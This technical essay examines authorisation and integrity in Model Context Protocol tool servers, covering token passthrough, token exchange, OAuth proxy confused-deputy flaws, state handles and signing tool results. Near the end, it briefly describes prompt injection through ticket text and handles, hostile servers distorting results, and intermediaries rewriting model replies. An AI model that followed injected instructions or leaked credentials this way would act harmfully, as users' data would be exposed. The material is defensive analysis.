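Forwarding Ana's token to the ticket service works only if one of the two servers skips an audience check. If the token names the tool server as its audience, the ticket service should reject it. If it names the ticket service, the tool server should have rejected it on arrival. When both accept the same token, the deployment has usually lost the protection that audience checks provide, and any other service that ignores the audience will accept the token too.

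The November 2025 version of Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. Rate limits and traffic monitoring may depend on knowing which service a token was for, and clients that use upstream tokens directly can bypass them. The tool server may be unable to read a token from another issuer, so it can't tell its own clients apart. The upstream service's logs may attribute requests to a source other than the tool server that sent them. A thief with a stolen token can extract data through a tool server that doesn't check tokens. Finally, a server that starts as a plain relay may need security controls later, and these are easier to add if the server has used separate tokens from the start.

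The last reason is mostly about convenience. The reasons about logs and theft are stronger, although a dishonest tool server could also misuse Ana's access with a separate credential. But a separate credential identifies the tool server to the ticket service, which can then limit, monitor or cut off that server without locking Ana out of everything else. With passthrough, the ticket service can cut off only Ana's own token.

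Some developers forward tokens knowingly. rmcp-openapi-server puts a tool server in front of ordinary web APIs. Its *Token passthrough violates MCP specification* acknowledges that the software sends the client's token straight to the API, and argues that complying with the specification, by having the tool server act as its own OAuth client, would raise several problems. *ADR-006* (2025), a design record for a tool server that connects agents to the collaboration platform Nextcloud, describes passthrough as one of two operating modes. In that mode the server neither requests nor stores refresh tokens, the long-lived credentials that a client uses to get new access tokens.

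Both cases arise from a legitimate need. Many upstream services return different data depending on which user makes the request, and a shared account hides the user's identity. Passthrough preserves it, and the operator doesn't have to protect a database of users' credentials. The developer of a tool server meant to work with any web API also can't know in advance whether a particular API will support a better method.

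This is a good reason to send Ana's identity to the ticket service, but a weaker reason to use passthrough. If one authorisation server serves both systems, token exchange conveys the same identity with the correct audience and takes one extra request. The choice is harder when an upstream service supports neither token exchange nor a separate login. The tool server's operator can then break the rule against passthrough, or comply by using a shared account, which may expose more data than passthrough would.

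Kraishan's census provides the best available count. The scanner looked for code that takes a credential from the caller and puts it into an outgoing authorisation header. It flagged 98 of the 14,353 scanned servers, or 0.68%. In a manual check, 33 of 42 such findings were real, a precision of 0.79, which gives a corrected figure of

0.68% × 0.79 ≈ 0.54%

with a 95% interval of 0.44% to 0.60%. That is about 77 servers.

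The corrected figure of 0.54% removes false alarms but doesn't add the cases the scanner missed, and Kraishan treats it as a lower bound. The true rate could be much higher. A manual check of 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing turned up two real problems, both token passthrough. That is 1.7% of those files, about three times the corrected rate, and the average scanned server had about 17 files, so the share of servers affected could be higher still. With only two cases, the 95% interval is wide (0.5% to 5.9%), so this result can't replace the estimate, but it strongly supports treating 0.54% as a lower bound.

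The denominator lowers the rate further because it includes servers that never receive a token, such as local programs that take their credentials from the environment. The share among servers that could forward a token must therefore be higher. However, the pattern may also inflate the rate somewhat by matching servers to which users deliberately send a key for the upstream service.

Kraishan counted passthrough together with a related weakness, in which servers give themselves overly broad permissions. One or the other appeared more often in remotely hosted servers (2.09%) than in locally installed ones (1.25%). A remote server that forwards Ana's token handles it on a machine she doesn't control.

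### A separate login for each user

The tool server can instead ask Ana to log in to the ticket service and approve the tool server itself. The protocol supports this through elicitation, in which a server requests input from the user. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two modes. In form mode, Ana types her answer into the assistant, so the client handles it. In URL mode, the client opens a web page and never handles what she enters there. Servers must use URL mode for passwords, keys and tokens.

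Suppose Ana asks for her tickets and the tool server has no ticket-service token for her. The server replies that it needs input and supplies a web address. The client must not fetch the page in advance, and it has to show Ana the address's domain and get her agreement before opening it. Her browser then loads a page on the tool server. The tool server should confirm that the person in the browser is the person who made the call. It then redirects her to the ticket service's login page, where she approves access. The ticket service's authorisation server returns a one-time code, which the tool server exchanges for tokens that it stores under Ana's identity.

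Meanwhile, the client has received confirmation only that Ana agreed to open the page, and it gets no notice of whether she finished. The client sends the original request again, and the tool server checks whether it now has a token for her. If so, the server fetches the tickets.

The ticket service can now apply Ana's own permissions, and its authorisation server identifies the tool server as a registered client that she approved. Someone who steals an access token can reach her tickets, within the scopes she granted, until it expires. A stolen refresh token lasts longer. A breach of the tool server's token store would be more serious, because the store holds such tokens for every user who has connected. Operators who choose this arrangement must protect that store, and the specification makes the server responsible for storing and managing the tokens.

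Companies with many tool servers can handle this job in one place. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a gateway between clients and tool servers that keeps each user's OAuth token and gives the client only an opaque session identifier. On each call, the gateway looks up the matching token, refreshes it if it has expired and forwards it to the tool server, which only has to verify it. The client can't leak the token because it never receives it, but it must protect the session identifier, which is the only credential it sends after login. An intruder in the gateway could also collect tokens for many services at once.

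Separate logins also create a confused-deputy problem. A tool server often uses a single OAuth client identity at the ticket service for all the clients that connect to it. After Ana approves that identity once, the ticket service may store her approval in a browser cookie and stop asking. An attacker can then register a malicious client with the tool server and send Ana a link. If she follows it, the ticket service detects the cookie and lets the request through, and the attacker's client gets access in her name. *Security Best Practices* requires such a tool server to keep its own record of which clients each user has approved. Before sending Ana to the ticket service, the tool server must show her a consent page that names the client, the permissions and the address that will receive the result. The July 2026 rules still require consent for each dynamically registered client.

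URL mode was introduced in November 2025, and the specification warns that its design may still change. Some clients may support only form mode. A tool server connected to one of these has no compliant way to request upstream credentials through the protocol, because it can't send a URL request and mustn't ask for a password in a form. The hosting company Vercel reports that, in practice, client support determines which mode developers can use.

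### Token exchange

With token exchange, Ana doesn't have to log in again. The tool server sends the token it received from her client to an authorisation server, which returns a new one that works at the ticket service. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an Internet Engineering Task Force standard, defines the procedure.

The tool server authenticates itself to the authorisation server and sends Ana's token as the subject token, which identifies the person it is acting for. It can add an actor token to identify itself. It also names the service where it will use the new token and the scopes it needs. The authorisation server validates the request, applies its policy and issues the new token. In the standard's worked example, the new token is valid for one minute.

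A request for several scopes at several services asks for every combination. If *S* is the set of scopes and *T* the set of target services, the rights requested are

*R* = *S* × *T*

If a tool server asks for "read" and "delete" at both the ticket service and the calendar in one request, it is asking to delete tickets as well as calendar entries, even if it only meant to delete calendar entries. The standard advises clients to be sparing in what they request, and the obvious way to keep the permissions separate is to make a separate request for each service.

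The new token can represent the tool server's role in two ways. Under impersonation, it names only Ana, and the ticket service can't distinguish the tool server's request from one she made herself. Under delegation, it also carries an actor claim, a field called `act`, which identifies the tool server as the party acting for her. Its main contents would be:

- issuer (`iss`): the authorisation server
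- audience (`aud`): the ticket service
- subject (`sub`): Ana
- actor (`act`): the tool server
- scope: read tickets

With these fields, the ticket service can record that the tool server read a ticket on Ana's behalf. It can also apply stricter rules when the tool server acts for Ana than when she acts alone, for example by letting her delete tickets directly but not through a tool. A token from a separate login may contain a client identifier that points to the tool server, but that field identifies a software registration and doesn't show that one party is acting for another.

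Ana's original token can also carry a `may_act` field, which names who is allowed to act for her. The authorisation server can check this field before it agrees to an exchange. If the work passes through several programs, nested actor claims can record the earlier ones, but the ticket service must consider only the current actor, not the earlier ones, when it decides whether to allow access.

The tool server needs to hold the exchanged token only for the length of the job, so it has no large store of user tokens to steal. A thief who gets one token can read Ana's tickets for perhaps a minute. The tool server's own credential for the authorisation server is more valuable, because a thief who has it can exchange any user tokens he also steals. If the authorisation server doesn't authenticate the party requesting an exchange, a thief can exchange a stolen user token without that credential,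 as Jones and colleagues warn.

An exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so if the company revokes Ana's original token, the new one generally keeps working until it expires. This matters more for a token that lasts a day than for one that lasts a minute.

Token exchange gives the ticket service the most accurate information about who is asking, but it also requires the most from the organisations involved. The ticket service must trust the authorisation server that issues the new token, which is easy to arrange when Ana's company runs both but much harder when an outside vendor runs the ticket service. The authorisation server may omit the actor claim, and the ticket service can use the claim only if its developers have written code to read it.

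### Which hop the newer mechanisms cover

The protocol's maintainers and the Internet Engineering Task Force are working on several replacements for pasted keys. Two of them, Enterprise-Managed Authorization and workload identity federation for MCP, secure only the client's connection to the tool server.

| Mechanism | Latest known state | Hop it covers |
|---|---|---|
| URL-mode elicitation | In the specification since November 2025; design may change | Tool server to upstream service |
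| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Stable since June 2026; optional | Client to tool server |
| Workload identity federation for MCP | Draft proposal in late August 2026 | Client to tool server |
| Workload identity in general | Task force draft, August 2026 | Any program to a service it uses |
| Token exchange | Published standard; MCP has yet to define its use | Tool server to upstream service |
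| Profile for actor claims | Individual draft, April 2026 | Any hop whose tokens name an actor |

**Enterprise-Managed Authorization**, the extension that lets Ana's company approve access centrally, became stable in June 2026, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026). Okta was the first identity provider to support it, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement. Anthropic and Visual Studio Code had added it to their clients, and Asana, Figma and Linear were among the first to add it to their tool servers.

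In Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the identity provider gives the client a temporary token called an ID-JAG, a signed statement that this user may reach this tool server through this client. The client exchanges the ID-JAG for an ordinary access token and, in the last step, calls the tool server. No step gives the tool server a credential for the ticket service. The tool server can't use the ID-JAG there either, because the draft standard bars its reuse at later hops, according to *From Humans at the Screen to Processes in the Cloud* (2026).

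The gap matters when an employee leaves. Model Context Protocol states that an administrator who revokes an employee's access at the identity provider cuts it off immediately across all clients. The identity provider can refuse to issue new statements, but if Ana once logged in to the ticket service through the tool server, the tool server still has her upstream token, and no step in the sequence requires it to delete that token. An operator who relies on central revocation has to delete the stored upstream tokens separately.

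For some products, the second hop, from the tool server to the service behind it, stays within one company. Atlassian, for example, runs both its tool server and the products behind it. After it checks the identity provider's statement, it still issues its own tokens with limited scopes. Its support for the extension was in private beta when it announced the feature.

**Workload identity** gives a running program its own identity, much as a staff account does for a person. The platform that runs the program, such as a cloud service, issues it a short-lived credential. The program presents this to an identity provider and receives another credential for the database or service it needs to use. *Workload Identity* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) describes this as a way for programs to authenticate without managing secrets directly. A tool server could use it to replace the static key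 in its settings, so a thief would find a credential that soon expires. However, the ticket service would still receive every request under the tool server's identity, and the tool server alone would have to keep Ana from accessing other people's tickets.

SEP-1933, a proposal for MCP, applies the same idea to the earlier hop, so that an agent running in the cloud can identify itself to a tool server. It was still a draft on 25 August 2026. In a roadmap published three days earlier, the MCP project named agent identity as a priority and promised a defined path combining workload identity, ID-JAG and token exchange. For now, the project lists two official authorisation extensions, Enterprise-Managed Authorization and one that lets machines log in without a user. Both concern access to the tool server.

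Tokens can already record who is acting on a user's behalf in the actor claim, but services don't use the claim consistently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards lack a common way to represent who is acting for whom across different kinds of token, which forces companies to invent their own conventions. The draft would standardise the claim's structure and add a label for the type of actor. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) deals with chains of several actors. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes best practices built on existing standards, with no new protocol. All three are drafts and could be changed or abandoned. An operator who needs delegation today can use the published token exchange standard,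 provided that the ticket service's developers agree on what the claim will contain.

### Whether the upstream service is genuine

All four arrangements let the ticket service check something about the tool server or Ana, but none of them lets the tool server check that it has reached the real ticket service.

That evidence normally comes from TLS, as it does on Ana's connection to the tool server. The tool server checks the ticket service's certificate before it sends anything, but this shows only that the other end controls the domain in the tool server's settings. If an administrator mistyped the domain or an attacker changed it, the check will succeed for the wrong service.

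Some tool servers let the caller influence the address they contact. Kraishan's scanner flagged 191 servers (1.33%, or 0.95% after correction) for fetching addresses without validating them. On such a server, someone could redirect a request without changing the server's settings.

A tool server that connects to an impostor also gives away its credential. If the credential is a static key, the impostor can use it at the real ticket service until somebody revokes it. The impostor can also misuse an exchanged token with the correct audience, because that audience is the real ticket service, where the impostor would present the token. A short lifetime limits the damage. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) protects the token further by tying it to a private key that the sender keeps, so nobody else can use it. DPoP is already a general OAuth standard, and MCP's proposal for adopting it was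 in conformance testing in July 2026. The ticket service would have to support it too.

A separate login lets Ana check the domain name on the login page before she types her password, but she can't see which address the tool server later uses to fetch the tickets.

There is little evidence on how often any of this goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues studied logins and reasonably assumed in their threat model that upstream services and TLS connections were sound, so the 325 flaws they found are not evidence about impostors behind the tool server.

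Even the genuine ticket service can return bad data. TLS guarantees that nobody altered the reply in transit, but the service may have sent an old copy, or an intruder may have changed the records before the tool server requested them. The tool server can check for some faults, such as a ticket without a number or date, or a count that doesn't match the total the service reports. It has no comparable test for whether what a customer wrote in a ticket is true, and the ticket service delivers the text either way.

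## Keeping each request tied to the right user

Ana may have to log in twice before her assistant can read a ticket, once to let her client use the tool server and once to let the tool server use the ticket service. Even if both logins pass all their checks, the tool server could attach Ana's ticket-service login to a client login that an attacker began. The attacker's client would then receive a token that gives it access to Ana's tickets.

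This kind of mistake is older than MCP. In *Back to the Future*, Luo (2025) describes research from the year before on 24 major platforms that connect people's accounts across services, including voice assistants and workflow tools. Wrongly linked accounts on these platforms could lead to account takeover or a privacy leak after one click.

### How one server comes to run two logins

Many tool servers issue their own tokens to MCP clients as well as checking tokens, according to Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth*, which reports on flaws the security company found in live servers. Issuing tokens makes them authorisation servers, but they are also ordinary OAuth clients of the upstream service's authorisation server. The specification calls a server with both roles an MCP proxy server.

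Operators build proxies mainly because most companies' existing authorisation servers don't let unknown clients register. Of 660 that Obsidian Security tested, only 27 (4%) supported dynamic registration. With a proxy, the operator registers once by hand with the upstream service, and the proxy accepts registrations from any number of MCP clients. Client metadata documents could make many proxies unnecessary, but only 3 of 78 MCP authorisation servers supported them in a test that predates the July 2026 revision.

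If Ana's ticket tool server is a proxy, her login runs like this:

1. Her client opens her browser at the tool server's login page, and includes its own redirect address and PKCE challenge.
2. The tool server asks Ana to approve this client.
3. The tool server sends her browser on to the ticket service's login page. It uses its own fixed client identity there and adds a value in a field called `state`.
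4. Ana logs in and approves. The ticket service sends her browser back to the tool server with a one-time code and the same `state` value.
5. The tool server trades the code for a ticket-service token and uses `state` to work out which client's login this belongs to.
6. The tool server sends a one-time code of its own to that client, which trades it for an access token.

Step 5 connects the two logins, but neither login's checks cover it. An attacker who began the client's login passes that login's PKCE check. The ticket service can't detect the attack either, because every request reaches it under the tool server's single identity.

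### An earlier consent and a new client

Archestra's *The confused deputy problem, MCP edition* traces the term "confused deputy" to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Hardy's example was a compiler with permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output there, and it did. In an MCP proxy, the tool server is the deputy, and it misuses the approval Ana gave to a different client.

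The attacker relies on the cookie in which the ticket service stored Ana's earlier consent. According to the current version of the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the attack needs four conditions at once: a fixed client identity upstream, dynamic registration of MCP clients, the consent cookie, and a proxy that doesn't ask for consent to each client. The proxy's operator usually can't control the cookie, and the fixed identity is the reason for having a proxy, so the practical remedy is for the proxy to require consent for each client and check it before step 3. A proxy that accepts client metadata documents instead of dynamic registration needs the same check, since anyone with a domain can publish such a document.

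Some of the servers that Obsidian Security examined did ask for consent, but on a generic page that left out the client's name or redirect address, so users had little reason to refuse.

A clear consent page can also fail if the wrong person approves it. An attacker can approve his own client in his own browser, and then get Ana to complete only the ticket-service part of the login. The tool server has a consent on record and a genuine login from Ana, but they come from two different people. To prevent this, the specification requires the proxy to tie the login to one browser. Once the user has approved the client, the proxy generates a random value, stores it for that browser and sends it upstream as `state`. When a browser returns from the upstream service, the proxy continues only if

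*s*(returned) = *s*(stored for this browser)

Each value works once and should expire quickly, for example after ten minutes. The proxy must not store the value in the browser before the user approves. Otherwise, an attacker could send the user past the consent page with a value that passes the check.

The browser check depends on the cookie that holds the value. Obsidian Security showed that an attacker who controls a vulnerable page elsewhere under the same parent domain could plant their own cookie in the user's browser and pass the comparison. Browsers accept a cookie whose name starts with `__Host-` only from the exact host it belongs to, and the specification now requires that prefix for consent cookies.

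These flaws affected well-known companies, including the payments company Square, whose tool server could query merchant data and process transactions. The server asked for consent but didn't tie the login to a browser, so an attacker could take over the account of anyone who had already authorised the server and then clicked a malicious link. Square's first fix restricted the redirect addresses that new clients could register, but the attack still worked through clients that had registered earlier and kept their old addresses. Obsidian Security reported its findings to several companies in July and August 2025, and the companies had fixed the flaws by late September. The specification added its guidance that November.

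### Routing data in the second login

Of the 119 servers Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 sent users on to an upstream service, and the team checked these for mistakes at this join. In 40 of the 81, the `state` value contained routing data, such as the redirect address of the client waiting for the result. The tool server then doesn't have to store anything, because the data travels through the browser and the upstream service and comes back. But anyone who handles the link on the way can read and change the data.

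The team decoded the routing data, replaced the redirect address and checked whether each server accepted the change. Seven of the 40 servers (17.5%) did. A server with this flaw can send a valid one-time code to an attacker even if it is correct in every other respect.

The team also compared the two stages of each login and found that 12 servers required PKCE from the MCP client but left it out of their own request to the upstream service. Eighteen servers had at least one of the two flaws, so one had both.

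The missing PKCE is probably the less serious flaw, because a tool server, unlike a desktop application, can store a secret securely. If the upstream service requires that secret, an attacker who intercepts the upstream code can't redeem it without the secret. An altered redirect address, however, gives the attacker a code from the tool server itself. The researchers confirmed both sets of findings by hand but stopped before taking over any real account.

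To repair the routing flaw, the tool server stores the client's identity and redirect address in its own record. It saves the record under a random value and sends only that value as `state`. When the value comes back, the server uses it to look up the record. If an attacker changes the value, the server finds no matching record, and the attacker can't edit the redirect address because it isn't in `state`.

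A server can instead leave the routing data in `state` and sign it cryptographically to detect any change. However, the signature doesn't show whose browser returned the value. An attacker could start a login, take the unaltered signed value and pass it to Ana. An attacker could do the same with a random value, so both designs still need the browser check.

### Servers that reuse one user's authorisation for another

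Even after a correct login, the tool server has to pick the right stored credential for each call. Suppose it holds Ana's ticket-service token, and her colleague Ben calls the same tool. The server should use Ben's token, or ask him to log in if it has none. If it instead keeps a single "current" token in memory and uses it for every caller, Ben gets Ana's tickets without attempting an attack.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion. (This group, based mainly at Shandong University, is separate from the Huang team that tested applications with poisoned definitions.) They collected the source code of 6,137 tool servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and built a program to examine it in three stages:

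- It finds the point where an incoming tool call starts to run real code, which varies because developers register tools in many ways.
- It follows each path from there to a sensitive operation, such as running a command, reading a file or contacting a service. On each path it looks for an authorisation check, and for whether that check depends on who is calling.
- Where the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the program runs the server, makes a controlled call and observes whether the call succeeds without a fresh authorisation.

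The program classed 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure. Adding up the study's figures for each category of server gives this breakdown:

| Pattern | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorisation check | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result stored and reused | 242 |
| Checks during calls that rely on shared memory or apply inconsistently | 1,639 |

The rows add up to more than 2,846 because one server can show several patterns. The breakdown covers only about 5,400 servers, but the denominator of the headline share also includes about 740 unclassified ones. Without them, the insecure share would be 52.7%.

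Many of the insecure servers have no authorisation to reuse, so the 46.4% doesn't measure how many servers confuse one caller with another. Only 242 clearly store one approval and apply it to everyone. The 1,639 in the last row may include many more, but some servers in that group just have inconsistent checks.

The totals also don't separate remote servers from local ones. A local server that only Ana's assistant can reach has one user, so storing one authorisation is normal. The same code becomes dangerous when somebody puts the server on a network for a whole team, which can easily happen if the server is useful.

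Huang and colleagues tested their program on 100 servers. It detected 92.3% of the authorisation checks in Python code and 90.1% of those in JavaScript and TypeScript. A missed check can make a safe tool look unsafe, so the insecure share may be somewhat too high. Popular servers were no more secure than obscure ones. Among those with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, 34.8% were secure, compared with 48.1% of those with 50 or fewer, although the popular group had only about 66 servers.

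Some servers, including ones for the messaging service Slack and for Amazon's cloud billing data, logged in once at start-up with a powerful credential and then used it for every caller.

According to Huang and colleagues, servers do this because language models can't be relied on to pass along a user's identity. That explanation fits servers without OAuth better than servers with it, because under the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules the client, rather than the model, attaches an access token to every request. A remote server that follows the rules can therefore identify the user each time, and only has to use that identity when it chooses the upstream credential.

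The study instead proposes that the server create a separate session for each client when it connects, and allow the client's later calls only within that session. Four months after the paper appeared, the protocol no longer had sessions.

### From sessions to state handles

Some tools need to keep data between calls. If Ana's assistant searches 4,000 old tickets, the tool server may save the search and return the results in portions. Until July 2026, a server could store this kind of data under a session ID. The client and server began with a handshake, the server could issue an ID, and the client sent that ID in a header with every later request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, the handshake was mandatory but session IDs were optional for servers.

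The July revision removed both. A server that needs to keep state between calls now returns a state handle, an identifier such as `search_9c41`, as part of a tool result. The model includes the handle as an ordinary argument in its next call. The protocol has no special field for handles, so the client treats them like any other text.

| | Session ID | State handle |
|---|---|---|
| Where it travels | A request header | Tool results and tool arguments |
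| Does the model see it? | No | Yes |
| What it refers to | Everything stored for one session | One search, shopping cart or other item |
| Proof of identity? | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Hard to guess? | Required | Recommended |
| Tied to the verified user? | Recommended | Recommended |

The identity company Descope observes that the rule for tying state to a user has nearly the same wording as before the change. Under Model Context Protocol's November 2025 guidance, servers were to store session data under the user's ID together with the session ID. The current guidance replaces the session ID with the handle. In both versions the user ID comes from the verified token, so the caller can't choose it. If Ben presents Ana's handle, the server looks for a search stored under Ben's ID and that handle, finds none and refuses the request.

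The server has to repeat this check on every request, because no session carries over an earlier result. It must also take the identity only from the token. Requests now include a metadata field that clients fill in themselves. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the internet security company Akamai warn that a server that trusts this field could accept a caller's own claim to be an administrator. If a team shares one API key, the check can't distinguish Ana from Ben, because both present the same identity.

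### The argument over visible handles

The protocol's maintainers had several reasons to remove sessions. Model Context Protocol's proposal for a stateless design explains that a session tied a client to the one machine that held its state, which made it hard to spread requests over many machines. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) adds that the length of a session was unpredictable. ChatGPT opened a new one for each tool call, many desktop applications kept one from launch until exit, and web applications typically opened one for each page load. A ticket server's developer therefore couldn't know whether a saved search would disappear before the next call or be shared by every conversation in the window.

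Sessions also gave each connection only one set of state. With handles, two agents can share a shopping cart while each uses its own browser, because the model passes the same cart handle to both and a different browser handle to each. A handle is part of the saved conversation, so it is still there when Ana reopens the chat the next day. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that auditors can also see it there.

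Few developers had to rewrite much code. Alexander reports a survey in which a language model classified the code in 1,000 randomly chosen open-source server repositories. The code in 90% of them didn't refer to session IDs. Only 2.5% stored application data under a session ID, and 0.5% tied login data to one. An open-source sample like this may underrepresent commercial gateways, which often depended on sessions to route traffic.

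The critics object to putting the identifier in the conversation. Pik (2026), writing for Backslash, a company that sells protection for the machines agents run on, argues in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* that the old protocol kept the session ID in a header that the model never received and so couldn't leak. A handle is part of the conversation, which people paste into support tickets and chat channels, and "whoever has the string can now gain access". Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, adds that injected instructions could make the model reveal a handle or use one the attacker supplied.

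A leaked handle gives no access if the server checks it against the caller's token, so Ben gains nothing by copying Ana's handle. The same check protects Ana if an attacker plants his own handle in her conversation, because the server refuses a handle that isn't hers. Alexander compares handles to the document IDs in Google Docs links, which appear in browser histories while a separate access list determines who can open the document.

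Pik also makes the old arrangement sound safer than it was by describing session IDs as bound to a user or connection. Alexander cites the official Python development kit, whose session manager looked up each session by its ID alone and didn't check that the user making the request had created it. Any other logged-in user who obtained the ID could take over the session.

The critics are right that more people and programs can now read the identifier, so a server that omits the check is more exposed than before. Zavodchik and colleagues credit the revision with ending session hijacking at the protocol level, but they note that each developer now has to build the replacement. They make the same point about state that the client holds for the server during a task and returns later, for instance while the server waits for a person's approval. The specification tells servers to verify that nobody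 has altered this state, but it doesn't prescribe a method. The record or signature that protects routing data would work here too.

A server without authentication has no caller identity to check, and there Pik's description is accurate. The handle is then the only credential, like a link that anyone can open. Alexander recommends that such handles have at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. If *N* handles are live and an attacker makes *g* guesses, the chance that any guess succeeds is about

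*P* ≈ *gN* / 2¹²⁸

With a million live handles and a trillion guesses, *P* is about 3 × 10⁻²¹. A random UUID, one suggested format, has only 122 random bits, but this makes no practical difference. Randomness protects against guessing, but not against someone who has read the handle in a transcript. In that case, only the expiry date limits the damage.

The maintainers' documents differ slightly on sharing handles. Alexander considers it an advantage that Ana could pass a handle to a colleague, while the security guidance recommends that a server reject a handle from anyone except the user it belongs to. A server can satisfy both aims by keeping a list of the users allowed to use each handle and accepting calls only from users on that list. The list for Ana's handle starts with only Ana, and she can add Ben, but copying the handle's text should never add anyone.

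An ownership check can't detect a mix-up among Ana's own handles. Suppose she has one saved search for billing complaints and another for refund requests. If the model sends the wrong handle, the check succeeds because the token and the handle both belong to her, and the server returns the wrong tickets.

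## What a client can verify about a tool result

Ana's client has received a list of twelve new tickets from the tool server. The model will base its summary on this list, so the client should check it before the model reads it. The client has five things to check, and no single method covers them all.

| Question about the list | Method | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did it come from this tool server? | TLS or a signature | The server may be dishonest |
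| Did anyone alter it on the way? | TLS on a direct connection, a signature across intermediaries | The data may have been wrong before the server sent it |
| Is it fresh? | Timestamps and replay protection | A new message can contain old data |
| Is it well formed? | An output schema | A valid text field can hold any text |
| Is it true? | Independent checking | The second source may share the error |

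### What a signature adds to TLS

If Ana's client connects directly to the tool server, TLS shows which domain sent the list and that nobody changed it in transit. That protection ends at the machine that decrypts the traffic, which in some companies is a gateway between clients and tool servers. The July 2026 revision made gateways easier to run. Model Context Protocol explains that each request now names its method and tool in headers, so a gateway no longer has to parse the whole message.

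But a gateway that reads those headers has already decrypted the traffic, so it can also read and change the tickets. Ana's client has a valid TLS connection to the gateway, and the gateway has another to the tool server. Neither connection shows that the gateway passed the list on unchanged. TLS also doesn't protect stored copies, so if a cache keeps the list for ten minutes before serving it, the list is protected only during delivery.

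A digital signature stays with the message, so Ana's client can check it with the server's public key however the list arrived. A sound design for the ticket list would compute

*σ* = Sign(*k*, *H*(*q*) ‖ *H*(*r*) ‖ *s* ‖ *t* ‖ *n*)

Here *k* is the server's private key, *H* is a hash function, *q* is the request, *r* is the list, *s* is the server's identity, *t* is the time and *n* is a random number the client sent with the request. The symbol ‖ joins the values. Without *H*(*q*), a dishonest gateway could answer a request for open tickets with a genuine signed list of closed ones. Without *t* and *n*, it could resend yesterday's list.

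*MCPSecBench* (2025), a set of security tests for the protocol, includes a formal version of the goal. For every message *m*,

Received(*m*) ⇒ Sent(*m*)

where Sent(*m*) means that an authenticated party sent *m* and nobody modified it. With a signature, the client can enforce this rule without trusting the gateway.

Some designs instead use a message authentication code, usually HMAC, in which the sender and receiver share a secret key. Anyone who can check such a code can also create one, so a gateway that held the key could alter the list and authenticate the altered version.

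*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) tested signatures on a neighbouring link, between a model's provider and the user's agent. An intermediary on that link can silently rewrite the model's reply, for example by changing code that the agent is about to run. The paper proposes that the provider sign the reply and a small program on the user's side check it. The program raised no false alarms on 694 genuine responses from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools.

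The choice of what to sign made a large difference. The signature detected none of the tampering when it left out the field that the agent executes. When it covered the surrounding prose, the check rejected every honest reply that an intermediary had reformatted. A signature over the raw bytes failed if even one field moved. The same choice would apply to a ticket server, which would need to put the fields in a fixed order before signing. A gateway that deliberately hides card numbers in tickets would still break the signature. It would then have to sign its own version, and Ana's client would again have to trust the gateway.

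*Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of the four model vendors it examined sign part of their models' output. Anthropic signs its models' reasoning blocks, and Google's signatures also cover tool calls. The signatures let each provider confirm that its own model's signed output has come back unaltered. They don't cover what a tool server returned, so Ana's client can't use them to check the tickets.

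### Fresh messages and old data

A client can reject a replayed message by checking its age and its random number. It accepts the message only if

*t*(now) − *t* ≤ Δ, and *n* has not appeared before

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, an extension to MCP that sets the limit Δ to 30 seconds and stores the last 1,000 random numbers from each server. A limit that short conflicts with caching, because the client would also reject a legitimate cached copy that was ten minutes old.

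A new message can still contain old data. At ten o'clock the tool server could sign data it fetched from the ticket service at eight, and the signature and timestamp would both be valid. The July revision added a lifetime field for how long clients may keep a copy, but it applies only to lists (such as the list of tools) and resources (files or records that a server offers for reading), not to tool results.

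A result's content can include a last-modified date, which the server supplies. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When MCP Servers Attack* that a hostile server can give a resource a very recent date, and the protocol does not check it. An honest ticket server could at least state when it last queried the ticket service, so Ana would know how old her list was.

### What an output schema checks

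A tool definition can include an output schema, which lists the fields a result should contain and their types. For Ana's tickets, the schema might require an integer ticket number, an opening date, a status of either "open" or "closed", and the customer's text. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires a server that provides a schema to follow it, and recommends that the client check that it does. The client could then reject a ticket with no number or with a status of "urgent".

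A strict field is hard to misuse, because a status that must be "open" or "closed" can't contain a sentence. But the customer's text has to be free text, so the schema accepts whatever the customer wrote. The server also writes the schema, so a hostile server can declare one that allows almost anything. If the client pinned the tool definitions when Ana approved the server, it can at least detect a later change to the schema.

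For compatibility with older clients, a server that returns structured data should also return it as text. The schema applies only to the structured copy, so a client that validates that copy and then gives the model the text hasn't checked what the model reads. Error messages also arrive as text, and the specification recommends showing them to the model so that it can correct its call.

### A correctly signed list that is still wrong

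The list can be false even if the tool server signed it, it is seconds old and every field fits the schema. For example, an intruder may have marked a customer's complaint as resolved in the ticket service. The tool server's signature would still be valid, because the server copied the altered record accurately.

The tool server itself may also distort the data. Zhao and colleagues describe a server that relays an investment firm's recommendations and adds stocks the firm never mentioned. Another returns a genuine system log but adds a note that someone has already fixed the problems in it. A signature on either reply would correctly identify the server that sent it, but would not show whether the content is accurate.

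The list may also be incomplete. If the ticket service had fourteen new tickets and the server returned twelve, the client cannot tell from the signature that two are missing. A genuine ticket can also be hostile, because a customer may have written instructions for the model in it.

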